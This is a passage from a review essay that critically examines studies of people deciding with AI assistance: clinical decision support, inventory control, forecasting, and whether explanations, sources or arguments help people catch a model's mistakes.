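Some of the potential gain was lost because physicians didn't consult the assistant in many cases. They messaged it in 222 of the 404 cases where they were allowed to use AI, although they used a different AI product in some of the others. When they did consult the assistant, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and longer conversations weren't associated with better plans.

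The transcripts also show that physicians often left appropriate actions out of their plans after GPT-5.4 had recommended them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added every recommendation they received to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and the assistant's advice in the same conversations. The physicians must therefore have contributed appropriate actions that the assistant had not mentioned.

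The combined plans require no judgement about which recommendations are good, yet they did better on this score than the physicians' own selections from the advice. Users' lack of medical knowledge could explain a similar loss in the Oxford trial, but these physicians could presumably understand what they read.

However, the scoring probably exaggerates the loss. Suppose a physician's plan has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.64. If adding the assistant's recommendations raises recall to 0.75 and lowers precision to 0.85, the score rises to 0.80. The score favors longer plans as long as most of the additions are sound. The raters also ignored financial costs, so a physician who skipped a harmless but low-value test to save money could lose points but not gain any. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, so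 some physicians may have lost points for follow-up visits they intended to arrange but didn't write down.

The study also compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI, and found a larger difference than between the assigned conditions. But physicians chose when to use it, and may have done so on cases that suited it or because they were already skilled with such tools. The comparison between assigned conditions is therefore better evidence of the effect of having access to the assistant.

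### Nine datasets and few chances to correct the model

The combined plans could draw on both the person and the model because a plan has many parts. When a question has only one answer, someone has to choose between the person's and the model's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined how much choosing between them could help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering tasks including graduate-level science, fact-finding, comprehension of long texts and the detection of deceptive behaviour. They recruited more than 420 people online, and three to five of them answered each question. The model was GPT-5-mini.

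On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of people were right 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have scored about 78%.

The best rule that Xu and colleagues found for choosing between the model's answers and people's answers was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points (four answers) better than the model alone. The study was far too small to show that this gain was real. The rules relied mainly on how confident the model and the people were, which did not work because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception datasets, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

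The researchers then focused on questions where the model was least confident and people seemed most likely to help. They showed participants the model's top two answers, each with a brief explanation. On these 122 test questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone got 37.7%, so people with its help scored higher by the equivalent of less than one question.

Most of this improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The model got 37.7% of questions right, so gains on those questions account for about two thirds of the overall improvement (0.377 × 17.4 = 6.6 of the 9.9 points). The remaining gain may not show that people caught the model's errors by themselves, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct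 when the first was wrong and participants could have copied it, though they tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second.

Another form of help was to divide each question into about nine smaller ones and ask people mainly about those where the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the long texts, lowered it by 41.7 points on the graduate science questions, and made no difference to the detection of deception. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. People who may have been good at spotting deception therefore had no chance to use that skill.

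These results come from members of the public, and experts would probably do better on the science questions. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and newer ones outperform it. A better model would make fewer mistakes for people to correct, though experts might recognise more of the mistakes that remained.

### When people and a model beat both

In an inventory game, people working with a model did better than people or models alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 69 participants in a classroom experiment to manage stock for three products based on real sales data. Each period, players chose how many units to order without knowing future demand. They earned a profit on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Deliveries could arrive late, and some orders never arrived.

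A standard ordering algorithm calculated a recommendation from past demand. In some conditions, a language model received this figure and could change it using the product description and the date. Each participant played once in each of the three arrangements that included a person.

| Who decides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
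| Model that sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's recommendation earned about 10% more than people without the model or the model alone, whichever earned more. The people without the model still had the algorithm's help, so this is synergy relative to ordinary practice rather than to unaided people.

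Participants tended to depart from the model's recommendation in situations it got wrong. They responded to sudden changes in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In the game with lost orders, the algorithm kept counting missing shipments as stock on the way, and the model did not always detect this. Participants more often realised that the goods were not coming and ordered more.

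The inventory game differed from the nine-dataset study in several ways that could explain the result. People and the model were almost equally good at the game, whereas GPT-5-mini was 19 points ahead of the public in the nine-dataset study. Players also saw what happened after each order, so if the shelves kept running empty, they could tell that the recommendations were too low and correct the next one. They could adjust a recommendation by any amount, while someone answering a multiple-choice question can only keep an answer or replace it. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered most.

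Control over individual orders mattered. When participants could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the reward was 0.464, no better than when they worked without the model. They may have noticed the same problems, but they had to wait to raise them and then rely on the model to turn their advice into the right order.

An average gain of this kind can arise even if no individual beats both the model and their own unaided score. Suppose a model scores 60, half of the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 80. If the weaker half copy the model and score 60, while the stronger half ignore it and still score 80, the average is 70. That is higher than the 60 that the model and the average person each score alone.

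Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many individuals must have exceeded both. Let a be the better of a person's score alone and the model's score, and b the same person's score with the model. No participant played the same game both ways, but the researchers could compare the distributions of a and b across different people. Let F_a(t) and F_b(t) be the shares of people for whom a and b are at most t. They prove that

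share of people with b > a ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) - F_b(t)

For example, if 70% of people have an a of at most 0.5 but only 10% have a b that low, then at least 60% must have moved from 0.5 or lower to above 0.5. The estimated minimum share of people who moved up was 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products.

Only the first of these is convincing. The formula takes the largest gap in the sample, so with around 23 people in each group the result would usually be positive even if the model helped nobody in this sense. The average individual gain was clearly positive only for the first product, and it was slightly negative for the second. At least some participants seem to have used the model to do something that neither they nor the model could have done alone, but the experiment does not show that this was common for every product.

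### A clinical assistant in Kenya

None of these experiments affected a real patient or a real business. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has deployed an assistant called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check what clinicians enter in the medical record. It runs automatically during a consultation, so clinicians do not have to ask for its help.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at Penda, projected that the assistant would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. All the clinicians who used it and answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. The study also reported that these results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the assistant.

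A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure with the assistant were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two results point in opposite directions partly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, which the adjustment takes into account. At one clinic, for instance, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician who had the assistant. The adjusted result corresponds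 to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

The assistant had a clearer effect on the written record. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the assistant. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But these ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that checks notes could improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children.

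Better diagnoses could also have no detectable effect on the main outcome because nearly all patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, and a better plan can't prevent failure in a patient who would have recovered anyway. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

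As in the study of American physicians, much of the advice went unused. The assistant showed a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or potentially harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

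Clinicians in the trial received no extra incentive to act on the alerts, unlike in the earlier study, where the clinics actively promoted the tool. They may also have had practical reasons for not acting on some alerts, such as a patient who could not afford a test, that were missing from the notes. Even so, the figures suggest that a more accurate assistant would achieve little unless clinicians acted on more of its alerts.

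Michigan Public (2026) describes one visit in which the assistant changed what happened. Njeri, a clinical officer, says it led her to notice a whooshing sound in an infant's heart, a possible sign of a birth defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A specialist confirmed the problem and started treatment.

The assistant could not hear the heart and had only the typed notes. It led Njeri to look for evidence she could recognise herself, so she did not have to take its word for the diagnosis. A single story cannot show how often this happens, but it is a clear example of a model helping someone notice what they would otherwise have overlooked.

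### Forecasting assistants

Forecasters can check advice less easily, because the event they are predicting has not happened yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident.

According to the survey, the study did not isolate the reason for this gain, which has at least two possible explanations. People may have used the assistant's facts and arguments while discounting its exaggerated confidence, or its forecasts may have been good enough that moving towards them helped anyway.

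*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 78 people worked in teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams had access to a language model. The study sorted the people with a model into "Automators", who mostly adopted its answer, "Validators", who used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with it.

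These labels correspond roughly to different ways of using information, but participants chose their own style, and their choice was closely tied to their abilities. If the people who reasoned with the model forecast better, the method may have helped them, or better forecasters may simply prefer it. A study would have to assign styles at random to separate these explanations.

### Learning or copying

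People's decisions can improve because the model gives them a fact or a reason to use in their own judgement, or because they copy its answer. Copying is often sensible, and may be the best choice for someone who knows much less than the model. But a person who only copies repeats the model's mistakes and cannot do better than it.

A higher score does not show which of these happened. In the example of 100 cases, the person who scored 62 with the model adopted 16 of the 30 correct answers that only the model gave and kept 6 of the 10 that only they had. Someone who ignored the content of the advice and switched to the model's answer in a random 60% of disagreements would also score 62 on average, adopting 18 of the 30 and keeping 4 of the 10.

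We can tell the two people apart by looking at the cases that the model gets wrong. Working alone, the person was right in 10 of those 30 cases. Copying the model's answers can only lower this number, so a score above 10 would mean that the person had gained something else from the exchange.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) apply this test to two datasets. In the first, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The second is from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people worked alone or saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to it. The nine-dataset study allows the same comparison.

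| What people saw | Effect when the model was right | Effect when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with an explanation | Gain | Loss on every question |
| Two likeliest answers with brief reasons | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, possibly chance |
| A conversation | Gain | Gain |

When people see a single answer from the model, they seem to copy it. People also differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was. Someone who does well by deferring readily would do worse with a less accurate AI.

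In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Conversations with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points. Conversations with Llama raised it by about 16, even though copying all of Llama's answers would have lowered it. If people and Llama had made their mistakes independently, someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached about 73%, barely more than participants achieved with Llama's help. Riedl and Weidmann call the gain over working alone "synergy", but this is usually called augmentation, and synergy usually means also doing better than the model alone. People using GPT-4o met that standard too.

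This still doesn't prove that participants learned something. A question counted as one the model could not solve if the model failed it when working alone, but a user might have phrased the question better or pointed out a mistake, received the correct answer and copied it. Riedl and Weidmann found that the model gave better replies to users who took more account of what it did and didn't know. The person and the model would then have found the answer together, but the person might be unable to explain it. The two datasets also used different questions and different AI systems, so the ability to reply may not be the only reason for the contrast.

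Researchers can narrow this down further by having participants answer before and after they see the advice, as in the Chinese trial of health scenarios. Baek and colleagues point out that this does not work for linked decisions like those in the inventory game, where each order changes the stock the player has for the next one. Researchers then have to randomly assign people to different groups and compare the groups, as in that game.

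A later test on new cases, without the model, would show whether people learned anything they can reuse. But people who fail this test did not necessarily copy the model's answers. A doctor who learns that one patient's rash could be a side effect of a particular drug has gained information, even if it doesn't help with the next patient.

The most direct approach is to give people information without giving them an answer to copy. The forecasting experiment tried this on a small scale, with 30 people in ten teams using a "Socratic" model that withheld its answers. Ten teams are too few to support firm conclusions, but a larger trial could randomly assign people to receive only the answer, only a relevant fact or a prompt about where to look, or nothing. If people given only the fact or the prompt decided better than those given nothing, copying the model's answer could not explain the improvement.

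## When do explanations improve human judgement?

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. Researchers call this kind of supporting material an explanation, whether it is text or highlighting. An explanation might help people judge the answer for themselves, or it might only make the answer easier to accept.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes three common forms of explanation: highlighting of the input words that most affected the answer, a justification in ordinary sentences, and a chain of reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Sun calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal, such as deciding correctly. An explanation can be plausible without being useful, so the fact that people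 like an explanation doesn't show that it improves their judgement.

On average, explanations seem to add little. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, roughly half of the results came from people who saw an explanation. These people did not decide significantly better than those who saw none, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End*.

### What an explanation can add

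Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their headache came on suddenly and their neck is stiff, and it advises them to go to hospital because of those two symptoms. They already knew they had both. If they also knew how often such headaches are caused by bleeding in the brain, and how often the chatbot is right about such headaches, the explanation would add nothing.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let X be the facts of the case, Y the model's answer and Z an explanation computed from the two. Then the best attainable performance is the same with or without the explanation:

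R(X and Y and Z) = R(X and Y)

Once the ideal reasoner has the facts and the answer, the explanation cannot change the probability it assigns to any state. Random variation in a chatbot's wording doesn't change this, because it is unrelated to the truth. If the reasoner can also see everything the model used, the answer adds nothing either, and R(X and Y) = R(X).

Any benefit must therefore come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal reasoner, who knows every general regularity. For example, someone who doesn't know that a headache that peaks almost at once can be a sign of bleeding can learn it from the explanation. The result also doesn't cover explanations that add new facts about the case, such as a test result that the model found in a medical record and the patient never saw.

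Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people whose reasoning is limited. Some people take in the evidence imprecisely, like a patient who skims a page of blood results, and may find an explanation easier to interpret. Others understand the evidence but choose carelessly. An explanation can help them estimate how likely the model is to be right and decide when to follow it. But someone who knows nothing about either the subject or the model has nothing to compare the explanation with, and simply believing it is no better than believing the answer without an explanation.

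The same reasoning limits how much any explanation can help. Nobody who sees the case, the answer and the explanation can do better on average than R(X). The most anyone could gain is therefore the information value of the facts, R(X) - R(no signal). Their ACIV, here R(X) - R(D), is the part of that value that people's own decisions don't already contain. In the umbrella example, R(no signal) was -30 and R(D) was -16. If perfect use of everything the person can see reduced the average loss to 10 per day, the information value would be 20 and the ACIV would be 6. Researchers can estimate both before showing anyone an explanation, and neither depends on which explanation they plan to use. If the ACIV is close to zero, explanations can do little except correct people's bad use of what they already know.

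Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the decision, based on chest X-rays, whether to perform a biopsy. They estimate both values at about 0.12, on a scale where finding the disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy 0 and no biopsy 0.5. The recorded human decisions therefore appear to be worth almost nothing, probably because the researchers inferred them from simplified radiology reports, as in their earlier X-ray demonstration.

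### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can make a person and an AI together better than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The explanation must also make verification easy, since a person who has to solve the whole problem to check the answer gains nothing from having the AI.

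Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust it or search the maze themselves. If the AI draws the route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less time than searching. They then have to solve only the mazes where the line fails. This check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because there may be another route even if the one drawn crosses a wall.

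An AI's answers can be useful even when most of them are wrong, as long as people can check them. Suppose a person can identify 80% of a set of pictures alone and an AI can identify only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. They accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves, so they get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right. If they could not check the answers, they would do best to ignore this AI.

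On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful. The line through the maze is just as useful if the program found the route another way. Most explanations in earlier research describe how the model reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it. But the answer may be wrong even if the model did rely on those words.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. By their judgement, explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these and did not in the other 24. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five. They also did so in three of the 24, but in those three they did as much when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

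The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. At least one entry on their list is also doubtful. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which they helped write, lists what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI alone did better.

It can also be hard to say what counts as checking. In a variation on the maze, the AI recommends the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to that exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would, because people could compare the lengths. They would still have to trust that each line was the shortest route to its exit.

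Guo and colleagues reject the thesis as too narrow, arguing that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify an answer. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable for elderly patients doesn't show what is wrong with a particular patient, but it may lead a doctor to rely more on their own examination. Fok and Weld do accept that an explanation can help by exposing a blatant error, as when an AI bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. The disagreement is partly about whether this counts as verification. In both accounts, the person needs some evidence or knowledge to check the explanation against.

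### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that people could not do well just by copying it. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition.

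For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference for beer reviews, book reviews or LSAT questions.

Explanations had no effect on average, but their effect depended on whether the AI was right. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly by themselves, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them suspicious.

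A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues shows why higher accuracy is weak evidence that people have understood an explanation. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting ten random words raised it by 7. People alone were right about half the time and the AI 87% of the time, so people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

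Guo and colleagues also calculate that most of the explanations for the beer and book reviews contained almost no useful information beyond what was already in people's own decisions, and say that their method would have predicted the disappointing results. The latter claim seems too strong, because they also argue that an explanation can help by directing attention to evidence in the case, even if it contains no new information.

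### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations on two very different tasks. Their first experiment used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. The 27 participants, all master's students, answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.

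| When they answered | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. In a separate analysis of 206 responses, people's accuracy on puzzles that the AI got wrong was 34% both before and after the explanation, so they did not use the explanations to find its mistakes.

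Half of the explanations were short texts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others were coloured maps that showed which parts of the picture most affected the answer given by DCNet, a program trained on these puzzles. Participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but DCNet had scored 87.9% on a standard set of puzzles, and Claude had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the experiment. Participants therefore had little chance of learning how much to trust either system.

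In a second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose six puzzles that the AI got right and four that it got wrong, so anyone who always copied its answer would score 60%. Students without the AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The highest-scoring group of students saw the probability that DCNet gave to each option. They could have done better by taking the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart and keeping their own answer otherwise. This rule would have raised their score to 69.5%. The probabilities were on the screen, but the students evidently did not use them this way. The rule might do less well on other puzzles, since this result comes from only ten.

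The results for logic questions were quite different. In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
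| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored above 60%, which they could have achieved by copying every answer. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the explanations raised scores by 24 points. About 16 of those points came from accepting more correct answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Greater trust in the model could explain the first gain but not the second. Even with explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

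The result is less certain than it looks, partly because each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for the differences in both accuracy and recovery, so one is probably a copying error. Each student saw only four wrong answers. By a rough calculation, such a large statistic for recovery would require nearly every student to have corrected exactly one or two of them, so it more likely belongs to accuracy. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the model's explanations raised accuracy, but weaker evidence that they helped students catch mistakes.

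The comparison with experts is also misleading. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to explain all four options in one or two sentences each, and showed its text unedited. They took the expert explanations from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct options and added its own supporting arguments for the incorrect ones. So when the model was wrong, the expert explanation of its answer was a deliberate argument for the wrong option. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT-5 explains logic better than experts who are trying to help.

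No group answered the LSAT questions without the model, so we also don't know how much the model helped the students overall. The researchers recruited the students through university mailing lists and required adequate English, but did not test it. Some of the benefit may have come from reading each option restated in simpler words.

### Does the contrast support the verifiability thesis?

The logic questions fit the thesis fairly well, because a student can check the model's explanation against the argument, which is on the same screen. The model also discussed every option, which is like drawing the route to all three exits of the maze, so a student could notice if its reasons for another option were better than its reasons for the one it chose.

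The puzzles are harder to reconcile with this account. An explanation such as "each row gains one dot" should be easy to check, since anyone can count the dots. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to translate words into shapes, which would make checking harder than it seems. The explanations may also have been poor. Claude sometimes could not count the shapes reliably, so the researchers added the counts to its instructions for some puzzles. A miscount in the explanation may reveal a mistake, but the student still has to solve the puzzle.

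The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they differed in the model, the length and content of the explanations and the difficulty of the task. In the second puzzle experiment, even the puzzles differed between groups. Fok and Weld had also classed the expert explanations of LSAT questions as impossible to verify. If ChatGPT-5's explanations of similar questions are verifiable, then verifiability depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. Researchers therefore need to measure it separately from the result, because otherwise almost any result would fit the thesis. They could, for example, time how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation.

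### Persuasive explanations and arguments on both sides

A model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Depending on their group, they were given either no explanation or one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned the correct answer after each case.

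Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but more persuasive language did not make them follow it even more often. Perhaps the exaggerated language put them off. People who saw extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared.

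More agreement with the model could be expected to raise accuracy here, because the model was right about 70% of the time. If people had accepted 5 more predictions in every 100, regardless of whether the predictions were right, they would have gained 3.5 correct answers and lost 1.5, a net gain of 2 points. But agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, which would cancel some of this gain. A gain this small would also be hard to detect with 40 people in each combination of task and explanation.

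The explanations were mostly based only on the table, so they gave people little to check. Someone can confirm that a student studies for five to ten hours a week, but can't tell from that whether the student will pass.

Seeing arguments both for and against an AI's answer might make people trust it less. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school and so could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were right. Half of the answers were right. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table shows how often participants accepted right and wrong answers.

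| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full reasoning were correct just as often as people who saw both sides, and both groups accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. Those who saw both sides were more cautious. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they would accept about 8 fewer of each. This is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be for a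 drug dose.

With about 200 judgements per group, even the difference between 54% and 60% could be due to chance. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although the full reasoning was one of the two explanations with the best results.

### Sources and contradictions

Unlike most explanations, sources can contain information that is in neither the question nor the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the two in a preregistered experiment. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared chatbot answers, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

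Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, as one would expect if some people used the sources to check the answers. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had vetted the sources for quality. Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that are wrong or don't support the chatbot's answer, and these could make a bad answer look reliable.

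Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader can easily notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, for example if an explanation mentions three Olympics hosted by a city but lists only two years. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so the effect could reflect something else about those three questions. The other nine explanations were consistent and gave readers no such warning.

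Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. On the same page, people could click to open two documents that the AI had used. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between the documents.

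| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to this. But people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open every document, so they seem to have treated it as a partial substitute for reading them all. This did no measurable harm in the experiment and may have saved time.

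Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI's verdicts. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and some read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that people would pay more attention to the AI. Someone with two relevant documents and enough time may not need the AI's explanation.

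Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess the sources, and a few assumed a source was respectable because its document included statistics.

### When an explanation is worth reading

People could check the most helpful explanations against material in front of them that could settle the question. The clearest case is the LSAT explanations, which covered the alternatives as well as the model's choice. The reader must also know enough to recognise a good reason. Palod and colleagues found that the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed most helpful on problems people found familiar, while arguments on both sides seemed most helpful on problems they could not solve.

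Explanations added little when the visible facts left the outcome uncertain, as with the student's grades, or when people could read the evidence themselves. They misled people when they supported a wrong answer with an argument that readers could not test. Designing explanations around the mistakes people make may partly solve these problems. ILIV-SHAP does this, as does *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains explanations on records of human decisions.

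People can sometimes check every fact in an explanation and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot tells the person with the sudden headache that it is probably tension, because they have been under stress and have spent all day at a screen. They can confirm both facts, and may feel reassured. But people with a bleed can also have had a stressful day at a screen, so neither fact helps to rule one out. A better explanation would be that tension headaches usually build up gradually, while the pain from a bleed often peaks almost immediately. The person can compare this with how they remember their headache starting, which could change whether they go to hospital.

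## Can a model be trained to supply what the decision-maker is missing?

Developers usually improve a finished language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each gets a score called the reward, and small adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct or on how much people like it. Neither measures whether the answer told someone what they needed to know. In 2026, researchers published two methods that try to reward this more directly.

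### Rewarding accuracy or approval

A model trained to be more accurate may improve mainly on cases that people already get right. Even if it improves where people are weak, they may not follow its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people ignore advice when they feel confident, and that when they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often the AI agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about.

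An AI that is less accurate on the cases a person is unsure about can still be more useful if it agrees with them more often on the cases they are confident about. Suppose a person gets half of their unsure cases right alone, and follows an AI on those cases as often as it agrees with them on the confident ones. One AI gets 90% of the unsure cases right but disagrees with the person on 40% of the confident ones, so the person follows it 60% of the time and scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. Another AI gets 80% of the unsure cases right but disagrees on 10% of the confident ones, so the person follows it 90% of the time and scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%.

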